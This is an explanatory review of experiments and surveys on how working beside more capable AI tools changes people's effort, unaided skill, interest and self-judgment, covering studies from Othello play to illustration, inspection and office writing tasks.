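# How Working Beside More Capable AI Affects Human Motivation and Self-Assessment

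## What is measured: effort, ability and self-judgment with and without AI

Working or studying beside an AI that does the task better can change how hard people try, whether they enjoy the work, what they can still do by themselves, and how they judge their own ability. Psychologists, economists, education researchers and computer scientists study these changes, mostly through experiments. Because the changes often occur together, they are easy to confuse and need separate names.

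Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, asked people with little skill at Othello to finish a half-played game with help from a chat assistant, and then two similar games without it. In Othello, players flip each other's discs, and whoever holds more than 32 of the 64 at the end wins. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the researchers gave it the best next move at every turn. P1, a 69-year-old participant, opened with "Where?!" and then typed "now?" four times in a conversation that lasted 68 seconds. P1 won that game with 33 discs, but got 26 and 22 in the two games without the assistant, an average of 24, while the median player got 28.5. On a standard workload questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 7, P1's rating of their own success fell from 6 for the assisted game to 1 for the last unaided one, while their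 ratings of effort rose from 1 to 4 and frustration from 1 to 5.

*Unaided ability* is how well P1 plays without the assistant, so the 24 discs measure it but the 33 do not. *Self-judgment* is P1's opinion of how things went. P1 rated the round 6 out of 7, which is high for a game in which P1 asked the assistant for every move, but had rated their own skill at Othello at the very bottom of the scale before it started. The questionnaire measures *effort* as how hard P1 had to work, whereas studies of motivation usually look at how much work a person chooses to do, measured by output, time or voluntary contributions. The questionnaire has no item for *interest*, and frustration is a poor substitute because people get frustrated with games they love. Slashdot's *Does AI Really Make Coders Faster?* quotes, from MIT Technology Review, a software developer who made two separate complaints about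 AI tools, that they had weakened his coding instincts and that it was "just not fun" to watch the work get done for him.

These results don't show that the assistant made P1 a worse player, because Li and colleagues picked P1 as an extreme case and had no full score for P1's play beforehand. They had another 100 people play all three games without AI. The 111 players who had the assistant did much better than this group in the first game (27.3 discs against 21.5). In the other two games they did about the same, holding 0.25 more discs per game, a difference well within what chance could produce.

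### Assisted performance and the change in ability

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, supplies a notation for this. *Y* is the immediate output, such as the finished essay, the working code or the 33 discs; when the AI is available, *Y* is assisted performance. *K₀* is what the person can do unaided before a period of AI use, and *K₁* is what the same person can do unaided after it. The change in ability is

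ΔK = K₁ − K₀

Fan's *K* includes retention over time and transfer to new problems, so a quiz five minutes after the session measures only part of it. For P1, *Y* is 33 and a rough estimate of *K₁* is 24. *K₀* is missing, so ΔK can't be calculated.

*Y* can rise while ΔK stays at zero. If P1 plays whatever the assistant suggests, *Y* reflects the assistant's strength and would be much the same for anyone who could follow instructions. ΔK depends on what P1 practised, and P1 practised very little in 68 seconds of asking "now?". Fan draws here on a finding from the psychology of learning, known as desirable difficulties, that recalling things, monitoring one's progress and fixing one's own errors make practice feel harder but often make the learning last longer. An assistant that takes over those parts of the task also removes the practice they provide.

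ΔK turns negative only if the person loses something they had, typically because a skill goes unused. Fan therefore distinguishes people whose ability in a field is largely formed (the "stock" state) from people whose ability is still forming (the "formation" state). A person's state depends on the field, so a veteran programmer who picks up an unfamiliar library is in the formation state for that library.

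Comparisons between groups blur this distinction. In an invented example, two classes start at 50 points on an unaided test, and a month later the class without AI scores 70 and the class with AI scores 60. ΔK in the AI class is +10, so its students improved, but less than they could have. A headline about the 10-point gap between the classes would probably still describe it as AI eroding skills.

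Fan also separates the assistance on offer from the mental work a person does. *Z* is how the system is set up, ranging from handing over answers, through hints and feedback, to evaluating the person's own attempt. *A* is the share of the planning, producing, monitoring, checking and correcting that the person does. *Z* influences *A* but doesn't determine it, since a student can click through hints without thinking, or take a complete answer and test every line.

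The Othello experiment illustrates this because *Z* was the same for everyone who had the assistant. One player, P2, gave some reasoning in 78% of messages, had two misconceptions corrected, and got 41 discs with help and 36 without. Players who asked outright for a move more often tended to score higher in the assisted game (a correlation of +0.38) and lower in the unaided one (−0.22). Thinking aloud was not correlated with the assisted score but was correlated with the unaided one (+0.36). The two scores were negatively correlated (−0.31).

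But the players chose how to use the assistant, and someone who likes puzzles may both think aloud more and learn more. Li and colleagues checked whether each player's first move, made before help arrived, explained the pattern. It did not, though they concede that it was a weak measure of skill. Fan's review has the same limit. Its learning trials range from clear losses in unaided ability to clear gains, and three of them assigned *Z* at random, but none assigned *A*. The best available explanation is that the outcome depends on who does the thinking, but nobody has tested this directly.

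### Overestimation

Self-judgment needs a formula of its own:

overestimation = estimated score − actual score

Both scores have to refer to the same task under the same conditions, either with AI or without it. For example, a trainee lawyer might take a 20-question reasoning test with an AI and a matched test without it.

| Invented example | Estimated score | Actual score | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
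| With the AI | 17 | 14 | +3 |
| Without the AI | 8 | 11 | −3 |

The trainee overrates the joint result and underrates their own ability at the same time. The AI's answers read fluently, so the trainee overestimates how many are correct, and then gives the AI nearly all the credit. A researcher who asked only "how good are you at these questions?" could not tell whether the trainee was rating the joint result or their own ability. One who averaged the two errors would get zero and might report that the trainee's self-assessment was perfectly accurate.

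A related measure is calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Well-calibrated people are right about 70% of the time when they say they are 70% sure. Koch (2026) argues in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that output, understanding, calibration and self-assessed ability used to change more or less together, but that with AI they no longer do. Beginners could once see their inexperience in their own essays, but an essay written with AI can look like an expert's and no longer gives them that information. Koch's argument is a synthesis of other people's experiments and still needs testing as a whole, but the Othello results fit it in one respect. After the unaided games, players who had earlier had the assistant rated their success higher than the no-AI group did (2.95 against 2.51 on a seven-point scale), though the two groups had played about equally well. Self-judgment therefore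 shifted without a matching shift in ability, although this does not strictly show overestimation, because a seven-point rating cannot be compared directly with a count of discs.

### Study designs and their limits

The most informative design gives people AI and then takes it away. The fullest version, which *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes as common, compares people before they get the AI, while they use it and after they lose it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define the quantity at stake and call it the skilling effect, λ. It is the average result of people who had AI until now and have just lost it, minus the average result the same people would have had if they had never had it. Nobody can observe both histories in one person, so researchers assign people to groups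 at random. That makes *K₀* equal on average, and it cancels:

λ = K₁(AI) − K₁(no AI) = ΔK(AI) − ΔK(no AI)

Wang and Baiocchi interpret a negative λ as a sign of deskilling. In the example of the two classes, λ is −10 even though nobody has lost a skill, so this interpretation is reliable only for people who had the skill to begin with. For everyone else, a researcher also needs *K₀*.

Many trials cannot estimate λ. Some switch the AI on and off between cases for the same person, so the AI may already have changed that person before they work on the "without AI" cases. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. They propose giving some people the AI throughout and others never, while the rest gain or lose it at staggered dates.

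Short time frames are another weakness. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026) found worse unaided work after sessions of 10 to 15 minutes. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm, but its follow-up questions came immediately after the task, so the paper does not call the result learning. Neither trial can establish the effects of a year of use. Taking the AI away may also annoy people, so a low score can reflect a lack of ability or a lack of effort. Liu and colleagues saw people give up more often as well as perform worse, so the drop may be partly due to motivation. Low stakes add to the problem in online experiments. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) lists tasks of under five minutes and uncontrolled motivation among crowdworkers as limitations.

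In studies of real workplaces, people may refuse to work without AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, paid experienced open-source programmers to work on tasks they picked themselves, and randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the programmers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. This removes the cases where AI makes the most difference, so the study underestimates AI's effect.

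Comparing people before and after a rollout avoids the refusals and captures months of ordinary work. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that Polish specialists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they got an AI tool, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. But other things change over the same months, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) objects that this study cannot separate them from the effect of the AI. A better design also compares kinds of work that AI should affect differently. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) followed millions of interactions on a mathematics platform for eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and compared problems that students could easily hand to a chatbot with problems they could not, and supervised with unsupervised work. A general slump in student motivation should show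 up on both sides of those comparisons, while an effect of chatbots should show up mainly in unsupervised work and in problems that are easy to hand over.

Some experiments change only whether people believe an AI is involved. In November 2024 Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures and told them that either ChatGPT (GPT-4o) or a graduate student would decide their bonuses. The task was the same and the grading came afterwards, so only the label could affect the writing. People who expected the AI wrote longer captions (251 characters against 229) but spent less time on them (85 seconds against 94), so length suggests more effort and time suggests less. They were also more likely to use outside tools such as chatbots, which makes both measures of effort less reliable. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied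 Control Task* (2025), a human expert secretly played the "AI" teammate, and those teams still did worse than all-human ones. Such designs isolate the effect of believing that a machine is involved, but they cannot show the effect of using a capable one for months.

Surveys reach more people than other methods do, but they measure less. Lenharo cites a survey in which 70% of US nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. This is good evidence that they are worried but little evidence that they are losing skills, because people who misjudge their own ability will also misreport changes in it. METR found that programmers' reports of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable.

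### What "more capable" means, and when

In the Othello experiment, the assistant could identify the best move. Elsewhere, "more capable" means better on average over the tasks in question, so the AI can still get some of them wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI decides 90 of 100 insurance claims correctly and a clerk working alone decides 70 correctly, including 4 of the 10 that the AI gets wrong. A clerk who always accepts the AI's decision gets 90 right, and one who overrules it at every disagreement gets 70. To reach the best possible score of 94, the clerk must know that the AI is generally better and also recognize the 4 cases in which to overrule it.

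Late in 2026, AI performs very well at some kinds of work. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. AI is weaker at work that requires judgment. METR staff scored evaluations designed by AI and found none of them useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work, and none met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

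Most of the experiments on motivation and skill used weaker models than these, and results can change quickly from one model to the next. METR's programmers took 19% longer with AI in early 2025. In an experiment that began that August, some of the same programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Both comparisons concern *Y*, and it is harder to guess how ΔK will change as models improve.

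Older results may understate the effects of current AI, because a stronger AI gives people more reason to hand over the whole task and makes fewer obvious mistakes that would keep them alert. Older results may also overstate the effects, because a weak assistant's wrong answers can teach the wrong thing, and because the major assistants now offer learning modes that withhold solutions and guide the student. Fan searched for published evaluations of whether people learn more with these modes and found none up to mid-2026.

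## Effort while a more capable machine works alongside

People who work beside a better machine sometimes put in less effort. This is rational if an extra hour of work achieves less than it used to, but if they stop early when the hour would achieve as much as before, the cause is discouragement. Timesheets can't distinguish the two cases, so researchers also need to know what the extra hour would have achieved. A better machine may change what people expect to earn, how much extra work improves the result, how responsible they feel for the result, or whether they think their contribution matters.

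### Expected pay

*Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments* (Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues, 2023) kept the value of extra work fixed and varied only how well the machine did. Participants, nearly all of them Cornell University students, sat beside a robotic arm. Human and robot each counted the letter G in strings of 20 characters and gave each answer by placing a block in one of three bins. Each correct answer earned a point, and each person played ten paid two-minute rounds. The robot never made a mistake, but its speed changed at random from round to round, so it scored between about 5 and 45 points. Participants saw its projected score before each round. They averaged a little over 20 points, and the robot outscored them in more than half of the rounds.

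The two scores together set the person's chance *p* of winning a prize of up to $3.90. In the summer of 2018, 60 people worked under a subtractive formula, in which *h* is the human's score and *r* is the robot's:

p = (h − r + 50)/100

In the spring of 2019, another 60 people worked under an additive formula:

p = (h + r)/100

Pay in real jobs can resemble either scheme. A factory that judges its workers against the robots next to them has subtractive pay, while one that pays everyone a bonus for total output has additive pay. On a marketplace for freelance designers, a better AI might take customers from the humans or attract more customers for everyone.

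Under both formulas, one more correct answer adds exactly one percentage point to the chance of winning, however fast the robot is. Someone who weighs only the money against the bother of counting should therefore ignore the robot. Dreyfuss and colleagues predicted that disappointment aversion would keep people from ignoring it. On this theory, people compare what they get with what they expected, and they feel a disappointment more strongly than an equally large pleasant surprise. At a 30% chance of winning, another point makes a win more likely but also raises the person's hopes, so losing would disappoint them more, which cancels part of the gain. At 60%, another point mostly makes a painful loss less likely, so it is worth more.

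In the model, a chance *p* of winning a prize *v* is worth

pv + p(1 − p)v − λp(1 − p)v

The terms are the expected prize, the expected pleasant surprise and the expected disappointment, and λ is the weight of a disappointment relative to a surprise of the same size. Suppose that λ is 2, the prize is $2, and the person has 20 points. Counted in money alone, another point is always worth 2 cents. With disappointment included, its value depends on the robot:

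| Pay formula | Robot's score | Chance of winning | Value of one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtractive | 10 (slow) | 60% | 2.4 cents |
| Subtractive | 40 (fast) | 30% | 1.2 cents |
| Additive | 10 (slow) | 30% | 1.2 cents |
| Additive | 40 (fast) | 60% | 2.4 cents |

A fast robot should thus discourage people under subtractive pay and encourage them under additive pay.

The results were weakly consistent with this. Under subtractive pay, each additional robot point lowered the human's score by 0.043 points. Under additive pay, it raised the human's score by 0.023 points, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. The difference between the two formulas was clearer (p = 0.004). These effects are small. Under subtractive pay, replacing the slow robot in the table with the fast one would lower the human's score by about 1.3 correct answers out of 20. But money had little effect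 either, as an extra dollar of prize raised scores by only about a third of a point. Dreyfuss and colleagues suggest that the robot's effect could be larger in jobs where people respond more to pay, which their experiments could not test.

The robot had a larger effect on how people judged themselves. After each round, participants rated how confident they were that they could do the task well. When the robot's score rose by one standard deviation (about 14 points), this rating fell by 0.27 standard deviations under subtractive pay and by 0.08 under additive pay. Controlling for the person's own score barely changed the drop, so people felt less competent beside a faster robot even when they had counted just as many strings.

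By the definition above, the lost effort under subtractive pay is discouragement, because each additional answer was worth one percentage point in every round. Not everyone responded this way. When participants under subtractive pay explained how they had decided how hard to work, 17 to 20 described working harder when the robot was slow, while 6 to 10 described working harder when it was fast, evidently treating it as a rival to catch. The counts are ranges because the two people who classified the answers disagreed slightly.

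The evidence that the robot's speed caused the drop in effort is good, because the speed varied at random for each person. The comparison between pay formulas is weaker, because people were not randomly assigned to the formulas, the two experiments took place about nine months apart, and one paid $10 for attendance while the other gave course credit. The results under the additive formula count against a rival explanation, that people give up when the robot sets a score they cannot beat, because a fast robot set the same high score there and did not lower effort. If the pattern holds in real jobs, employers could limit the drop in effort by changing how they calculate pay.

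What people believe about a competitor can also affect their effort. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026) reports that people in an online all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and only one wins, escalated their bids against a competitor labelled human but held back against an "optimising machine". Bidding in such an auction can cost more than the prize is worth, so people who hold back may be avoiding a loss. The researchers also assigned the labels to whole sessions rather than to individuals, so other differences between sessions could have contributed to the result.

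### Returns to extra work

AI changed what illustrators could achieve with an extra hour of work. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) had 219 professional and student artists each draw two illustrations for passages from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. A randomly chosen 168 drew the first picture without AI and could use an image generator, Tiamat, for the second. The other 51 drew both without it. The best pictures won prizes of up to 10,000 yuan. The experiment ran in August and September 2024, when Tiamat was comparable to Midjourney and DALL-E.

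The artists recorded their work, and the researchers took a snapshot from the recordings every 15 minutes. At least five experts, who did not know which pictures involved AI, scored each one from 0 to 100. Pictures made with AI reached an average of 53 points after 15 minutes, a level that took an hour without it. They then improved more slowly. By one hour, another 15 minutes with AI brought no measurable improvement, while pictures drawn without AI kept getting better until about two hours. Among artists who used all 150 minutes, pictures made with and without AI were about equally good.

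Access to AI cut the time artists spent on a picture by 24 minutes on average, and 77% spent less time than they had on their earlier picture without AI. Most had worked until the time limit or close to it on the earlier picture, but many stopped after about an hour when they had AI, just when further work brought no more benefit.

Chen and colleagues also found that artists were about 3 percentage points more likely to stop working on a picture if it had gained 10 fewer points in the previous 15 minutes. This relationship was similar with and without AI. The artists were as willing as before to work longer for a given improvement, but AI had changed how much they could improve a picture in a given time. Despite the paper's title, this is evidence that they were saving effort rationally. The "motivation" in the title refers to the incentive to continue, and the experiment did not find that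 artists cared less about their work.

The average quality of the artists' pictures rose by 0.15 standard deviations with AI, which could be chance. The researchers note that 36% of artists scored lower with AI than on their first picture, and conclude that for these artists the weaker incentive outweighed the help. That is probably too strong, because some artists would have done worse the second time anyway. In the group that never had AI, the correlation between an artist's first and second scores was only 0.43. A better reason for concern is that only eight pictures per task won a prize. An artist who stops working when the average picture stops improving may give up a small chance of making an exceptional one, and the size of that chance cannot be judged from average scores.

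Saving effort is also rational only if people judge the AI correctly. People who overrate it will stop too early, and those who underrate it will waste time redoing its work. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a theory in which workers choose their effort based on what they believe the AI can do, and their misperceptions help determine whether a better AI improves the joint result. Weighing effort against its benefits in the same way can lead reviewers to check less carefully as AI improves.

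### Shared responsibility

Psychologists call it *social loafing* when people put less effort into a task in a team than they would alone. Human teams loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner does well, and when the members' work overlaps. A person who double-checks the output of a very good machine is in much the same position. The partner's quality seems to matter. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a paper on pairs of human inspectors, cites earlier studies in which people who worked after a moderately reliable partner did not loaf, and those who worked after a poor one sometimes put in extra effort.

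*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people put in less effort when a robot has checked the work before them. The researchers asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults. The images were blurred except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, which let the researchers record how much of each board the student looked at and for how long. Some students worked alone. Others received boards after a robotic arm had appeared to inspect them and mark the defects in red, though the researchers had actually prepared the marks. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, but after that the researchers left 5 of the last 24 defects unmarked.

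Students who worked behind the robot found 3.30 of those 5 defects on average, while students who worked alone found 4.23. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in the area they searched, the time they took, how much effort they thought they had made or how responsible they felt. Cymek and colleagues think that the students behind the robot looked at the boards less attentively, but the experiment did not measure attention directly.

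Shared responsibility is therefore only one possible explanation, and the ratings of responsibility don't support it. The students working behind the robot may have learned to trust it after 72 correct marks in a row. They also had only 5 unmarked defects to find in the entire session, compared with 96 for students working alone, and people tend to miss things that rarely appear. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with nearly the reverse pattern. People who packed cotton balls into gift bags alongside a robot tended to report less effort than people who worked alone, but they packed as many bags.

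People may even feel more responsible beside an AI than beside a human colleague. In one study from *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 people considered a case of discrimination in a bank's loan processing. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their own responsibility at 47.81 when their teammate was an AI and 40.81 when it was a human. The difference is modest, and taking blame after something has gone wrong is not the same as making an effort beforehand. But the result is evidence against the assumption that people automatically pass responsibility to a machine.

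People who can divide work freely with a partner hand more of it to an AI than to another person. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly paired 2,234 Americans with either a human or an AI agent to write advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The experiment ran in October 2024, and the agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o. It could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images in the same workspace as its human partner. People with an AI partner made 73% fewer direct edits to the text than people with a human partner. The AI did 58% of the text work, compared with an average of 50% for each partner in human pairs, which is true by definition.

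Edit counts alone understate the effort of the people working with AI, because much of their work had moved from writing to giving instructions. They sent 56% more messages, more of them about the task, and submitted 50% more ads per person. Independent raters preferred the human-AI teams' text but the human pairs' images, so the extra ads did not come with a general loss of quality.

Ju and Aral also found that in the minutes around a compliment to the AI's work, the AI's share of the text rose by 6.6 percentage points. Compliments between humans had no such effect. One reason may be that people hesitate to give a human colleague more than a fair share of the work, while an AI cannot resent it. Leaving more of the writing to a partner that writes well looks more like a rational way to save effort than loafing. But nobody in this experiment worked alone, so it cannot show whether people with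 an AI tried less hard than they would have alone.

### Whether one's contribution matters

Merely learning that AI has already done part of a job can also affect people's effort. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment run between February and April 2025 in nationally representative surveys of 3,628 people, 1,511 in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Participants read that many people drink too little water, then all rated the same three slogans for a campaign about it. A random half read that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and the other half read that AI-powered marketing software had. At the end, the survey invited participants to suggest a slogan of their own. This was optional, so a genuine suggestion counts as voluntary effort.

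About 26% of participants suggested one. The AI label lowered the share by 3.4 percentage points, a reduction of about 13% relative to that 26%. *When people think AI did the creative work*, the researchers' own summary for Brookings, calls the 13% an increase at one point, but the rest of the summary makes clear that it is a decrease. The label also made the task seem slightly less meaningful, by about 0.07 standard deviations.

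Most of the effect on effort came from the Netherlands, where effort dropped by about 4.5 points. In the United States, the drop was less than one point and indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two countries could be due to chance, so the effect may be real but small in both, or it may be mainly Dutch.

Nikolova and colleagues suggest that people see little point in adding an idea once a machine has done the creative part. They had also considered that people might want to improve on a machine's work. Participants had some reason to do so, since they rated the slogans as less creative and less persuasive when they thought AI had written them, and trusted the software less than the professional. If the existing slogans seemed worse, a new one should have seemed more useful, so it is unlikely that participants held back because they judged that their effort would add little.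 Discouragement is a more likely explanation, though participants may also have lost interest in a campaign that they thought relied on software, or assumed that nobody would read their suggestion. Participants did not consider the AI better than the professional, so an AI that was better might have a different effect.

An experiment by Abel and Johnson, which Nikolova and colleagues discuss, suggests the opposite. Participants read the beginning of a short story by GPT-4 and could earn the ending by copying out text for a minute. Those who thought ChatGPT had written the story copied about 19% more words than those who thought a human had. However, only people who chose to continue did the copying, and typing for a reward is different from volunteering an idea.

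A stronger partner can also make people try harder if the team cannot succeed without their effort. In tasks that depend on effort, the weakest member of a team often does more than they would alone, which psychologists call the Köhler effect. *Effects of the Interactive Features of Virtual Partner on Individual Exercise Level* reports that researchers have also produced this effect with software-generated exercise partners. One cause is that weaker members see their contribution as indispensable. This may be hard to recreate in office work or homework, because an AI that can finish the whole task makes the human's contribution dispensable.

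For *Why Put in This Much Effort?*, Tran, Harper and Price (2026) interviewed 13 engineering students near the end of an introductory programming course in autumn 2025. The course allowed AI for some purposes but not for producing whole solutions. Ten of the 13 had used outside tools such as ChatGPT for their programming.

Some students described using AI to reach existing goals faster. One cared about programming mainly for a good grade average and asked why anyone would spend an hour on an assignment that ChatGPT could do in ten minutes. This student worried less about programming in weeks when other courses had big deadlines. Another studied the concepts before a test and put less effort into the assignments.

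Others were discouraged, including some who used AI very little. Knowing that AI could do the assignment was enough to discourage a student, even without using it. A student who found coding exciting, and let AI check only syntax, said that spending hours on something an AI could do in seconds was "kind of demoralizing". Classmates' use of AI added to the discouragement. One student complained that people who used AI could get higher grades for less work, and asked "why put in this much effort?" Another would have felt more pressure to use AI if 90% of the class did, but guessed that only about half were.

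Twelve of the 13 students felt torn between learning through effort and taking the shortcut. Seven kept their AI use within limits that matched their values. Some of them reminded themselves that assignments were for learning, and some set a rule in advance, such as using AI only to check finished work. Five used it more than they thought was good for them. Tran and colleagues did not find that the students who held back valued learning more, though more of them had programmed before and so may have needed less help. The sample is a small group of volunteers, who watched a one-minute video of AI writing code before they answered the questions about motivation. The interviews show which reasons students give, but not how common each reason is or how much it affects their effort.

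Saving effort can be rational when the goal is to produce something but a mistake when the goal is to learn. An illustrator who stops after an hour gives up a slightly better picture, while a student who skips the debugging gets the same grade for the assignment but loses the practice. One student who regularly pasted errors into ChatGPT and used the code it returned described the trade-off as "more knowledge, but less skill".

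## Interest and persistence on returning to work without AI

Few people can use AI for everything they do. A manager might draft a performance review with a chatbot in the morning and plan a budget without one in the afternoon. If using AI in the morning makes the afternoon's work seem duller or harder, AI will affect effort even in work done without it. Psychologists usually explain such changes with self-determination theory, which Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed to account for why people do things for their own sake.

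### Three psychological needs

Intrinsic motivation means doing a task because it is interesting or enjoyable, not for pay or marks. *Self-determination theory and the facilitation of intrinsic motivation, social development, and well-being* (2000) traces it to three innate needs: autonomy (feeling that one's actions are one's own choice), competence (feeling able to meet the demands of a situation), and relatedness (feeling connected to other people). Situations that frustrate these needs tend to undermine motivation.

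People can also value a task they don't enjoy, like a nurse who keeps careful records because patients depend on those records. Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, count this as autonomous motivation too, because the nurse has made the goal their own. Deci and Ryan (2008) report that autonomous motivation predicts persistence, so people who lose interest should also give up sooner.

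Suppose the chatbot writes the performance review and the manager only approves it. The manager makes fewer decisions, so autonomy falls. Competence could rise or fall. Even if the review is the best one the manager has ever handed in, it only makes them feel competent if they think they deserve the credit. According to *Conceptualising Reflective Use* (2026), AI can strengthen people's sense of competence when it seems to extend their abilities, and weaken it when it seems to replace them. Relatedness may fall if the manager asks the chatbot things they used to ask a colleague.

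The theory therefore predicts less interest while AI does the interesting part of a task. But in the afternoon, the manager works without AI and makes all the decisions again, so autonomy should recover. Interest should recover with it, unless the morning has left the manager feeling less competent.

There is some reason to expect AI to take over interesting work. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 US workers to rate tasks they knew, from a set of 171. Workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with relationships and in-person contact. However, the researchers measured exposure with an index of patents, which indicates what AI could do or speed up, not how people use it. For example, a designer could keep doing the sketching and have AI convert the files.

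In focus groups for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students who had let AI do their work found the result empty, and participants said, "None of us felt like we knew more than the AI did." This is close to what the theory predicts, and the researchers believe that relying on AI had thwarted the students' needs for autonomy and competence. However, they used the theory to interpret the students' comments and did not test it, since they did not measure motivation with a validated questionnaire.

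### Interest after the AI is gone

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiments on returning to unaided work, published in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*. The four online experiments had 3,562 participants in total and used office tasks such as writing Facebook posts, brainstorming, drafting emails and writing a subordinate's performance review. Some participants used ChatGPT for one task and then did a different task without it, while others did both tasks alone (Fortune, 2025). The researchers asked participants how in control, interested and bored they felt.

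People who used ChatGPT wrote longer, more analytical performance reviews and warmer emails, but this advantage disappeared when they did the next task alone. Wu and colleagues report in *Research*, an article for managers republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership, that intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% and boredom rose by an average of 20% when people moved from working with the AI to working alone. Both stayed roughly steady among people who never had the AI.

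Percentage changes in ratings can sound larger than they are. In a hypothetical example on a scale from 1 to 7, a half-point fall in interest from 4.5 to 4.0 is 11%, while a half-point rise in boredom from 2.5 to 3.0 is 20%. Boredom may have the larger percentage change only because most people start out with little of it.

More surprisingly, people felt more in control once they worked alone, as the theory predicts, but their interest still fell. Wu and colleagues suggest that people feel disconnected from their work when AI removes the most demanding parts, which are often the most stimulating. That could explain why the task with ChatGPT was dull, but not why the next task was also dull, since it still had its demanding parts.

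So either something carried over from the first task, or interest was unusually high during it, perhaps because people enjoyed the novelty or ease of using ChatGPT. Both would produce a drop between the two tasks. To distinguish them, researchers need to compare interest on the second task between people who had AI for the first and people who didn't.

### Copying and collaborating

In an experiment by Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026), about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management each did two writing tasks that resembled their daily work, according to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*. For the first task, one group wrote without AI, another copied and pasted text from an AI, and a third wrote their own draft and then used the AI to refine it. Everyone did the second task without AI.

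After the first task, people who had copied felt nearly 20% less ownership of their text than people who had written by hand. They also rated the work as nearly 10% less meaningful and were nearly 10% less confident that they could do such a task without AI (a measure of self-efficacy). People who had collaborated did not differ meaningfully from those who had written by hand.

The losses in meaning and self-efficacy persisted after the second task. Penn State does not list ownership among the lasting losses, perhaps because everyone wrote the second text themselves. The lasting drop in self-efficacy fits the exception in self-determination theory, which is that interest may not recover if people come away feeling less competent.

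People who first copied the AI's text reported up to 29% more enjoyment and satisfaction with the result than people who wrote without AI. When they then had to write for themselves, both ratings fell sharply, and their satisfaction with the result was 21% lower than that of people who had written without AI both times. This was more than a return to normal, which would have left the two groups level. They may have compared their own text with the polished one they had just copied. They may also have put in less effort and written something worse. The drop was smaller for people who had collaborated with the AI.

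Yin thinks people enjoy using the AI because the task takes so little effort, and then become reluctant to do the same work without it. This agrees with *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025), in which people found test questions, planning and writing a poem more enjoyable and less taxing with the AI assistant Copilot. Copilot did not make a task in which they reflected on their own experience more enjoyable or less taxing.

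The group that copied was told to paste in somebody else's text and had no decisions to make, which may feel worse than choosing to delegate a task because one has better things to do. The whole experiment also took only 20 to 30 minutes, and participants did only one task without AI, so Penn State's conclusion that working without AI cannot easily undo the losses is too strong. The result for collaboration doesn't rule out a small loss either, since each group had only about 90 people.

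Other research also suggests that it matters which part of the work people keep. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that being passive in the early, creative stage of a project can reduce both people's satisfaction and the quality of their work, and that strong writers may be affected more. Nikolova and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and Amos in which people who read about imaginary jobs considered the work less meaningful when AI did the creative part, mainly because it seemed to offer less autonomy and use for their skills. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026), a study of 408 people who did a task with or without AI, found that AI reduced their sense of meaning and ownership, but less so for people who were highly satisfied with their jobs.

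Such losses are harder to find in whole jobs. Nikolova and colleagues cite research from Finland in which people who used AI more were no less satisfied with their jobs and slightly more engaged in them. In another study they cite, occupations more exposed to AI did not generally have lower job satisfaction, although people who worked with AI directly reported slightly lower well-being. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang, access to ChatGPT raised job satisfaction, but the effect was gone after two weeks. Students who learn with AI also often report more motivation (*Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*).

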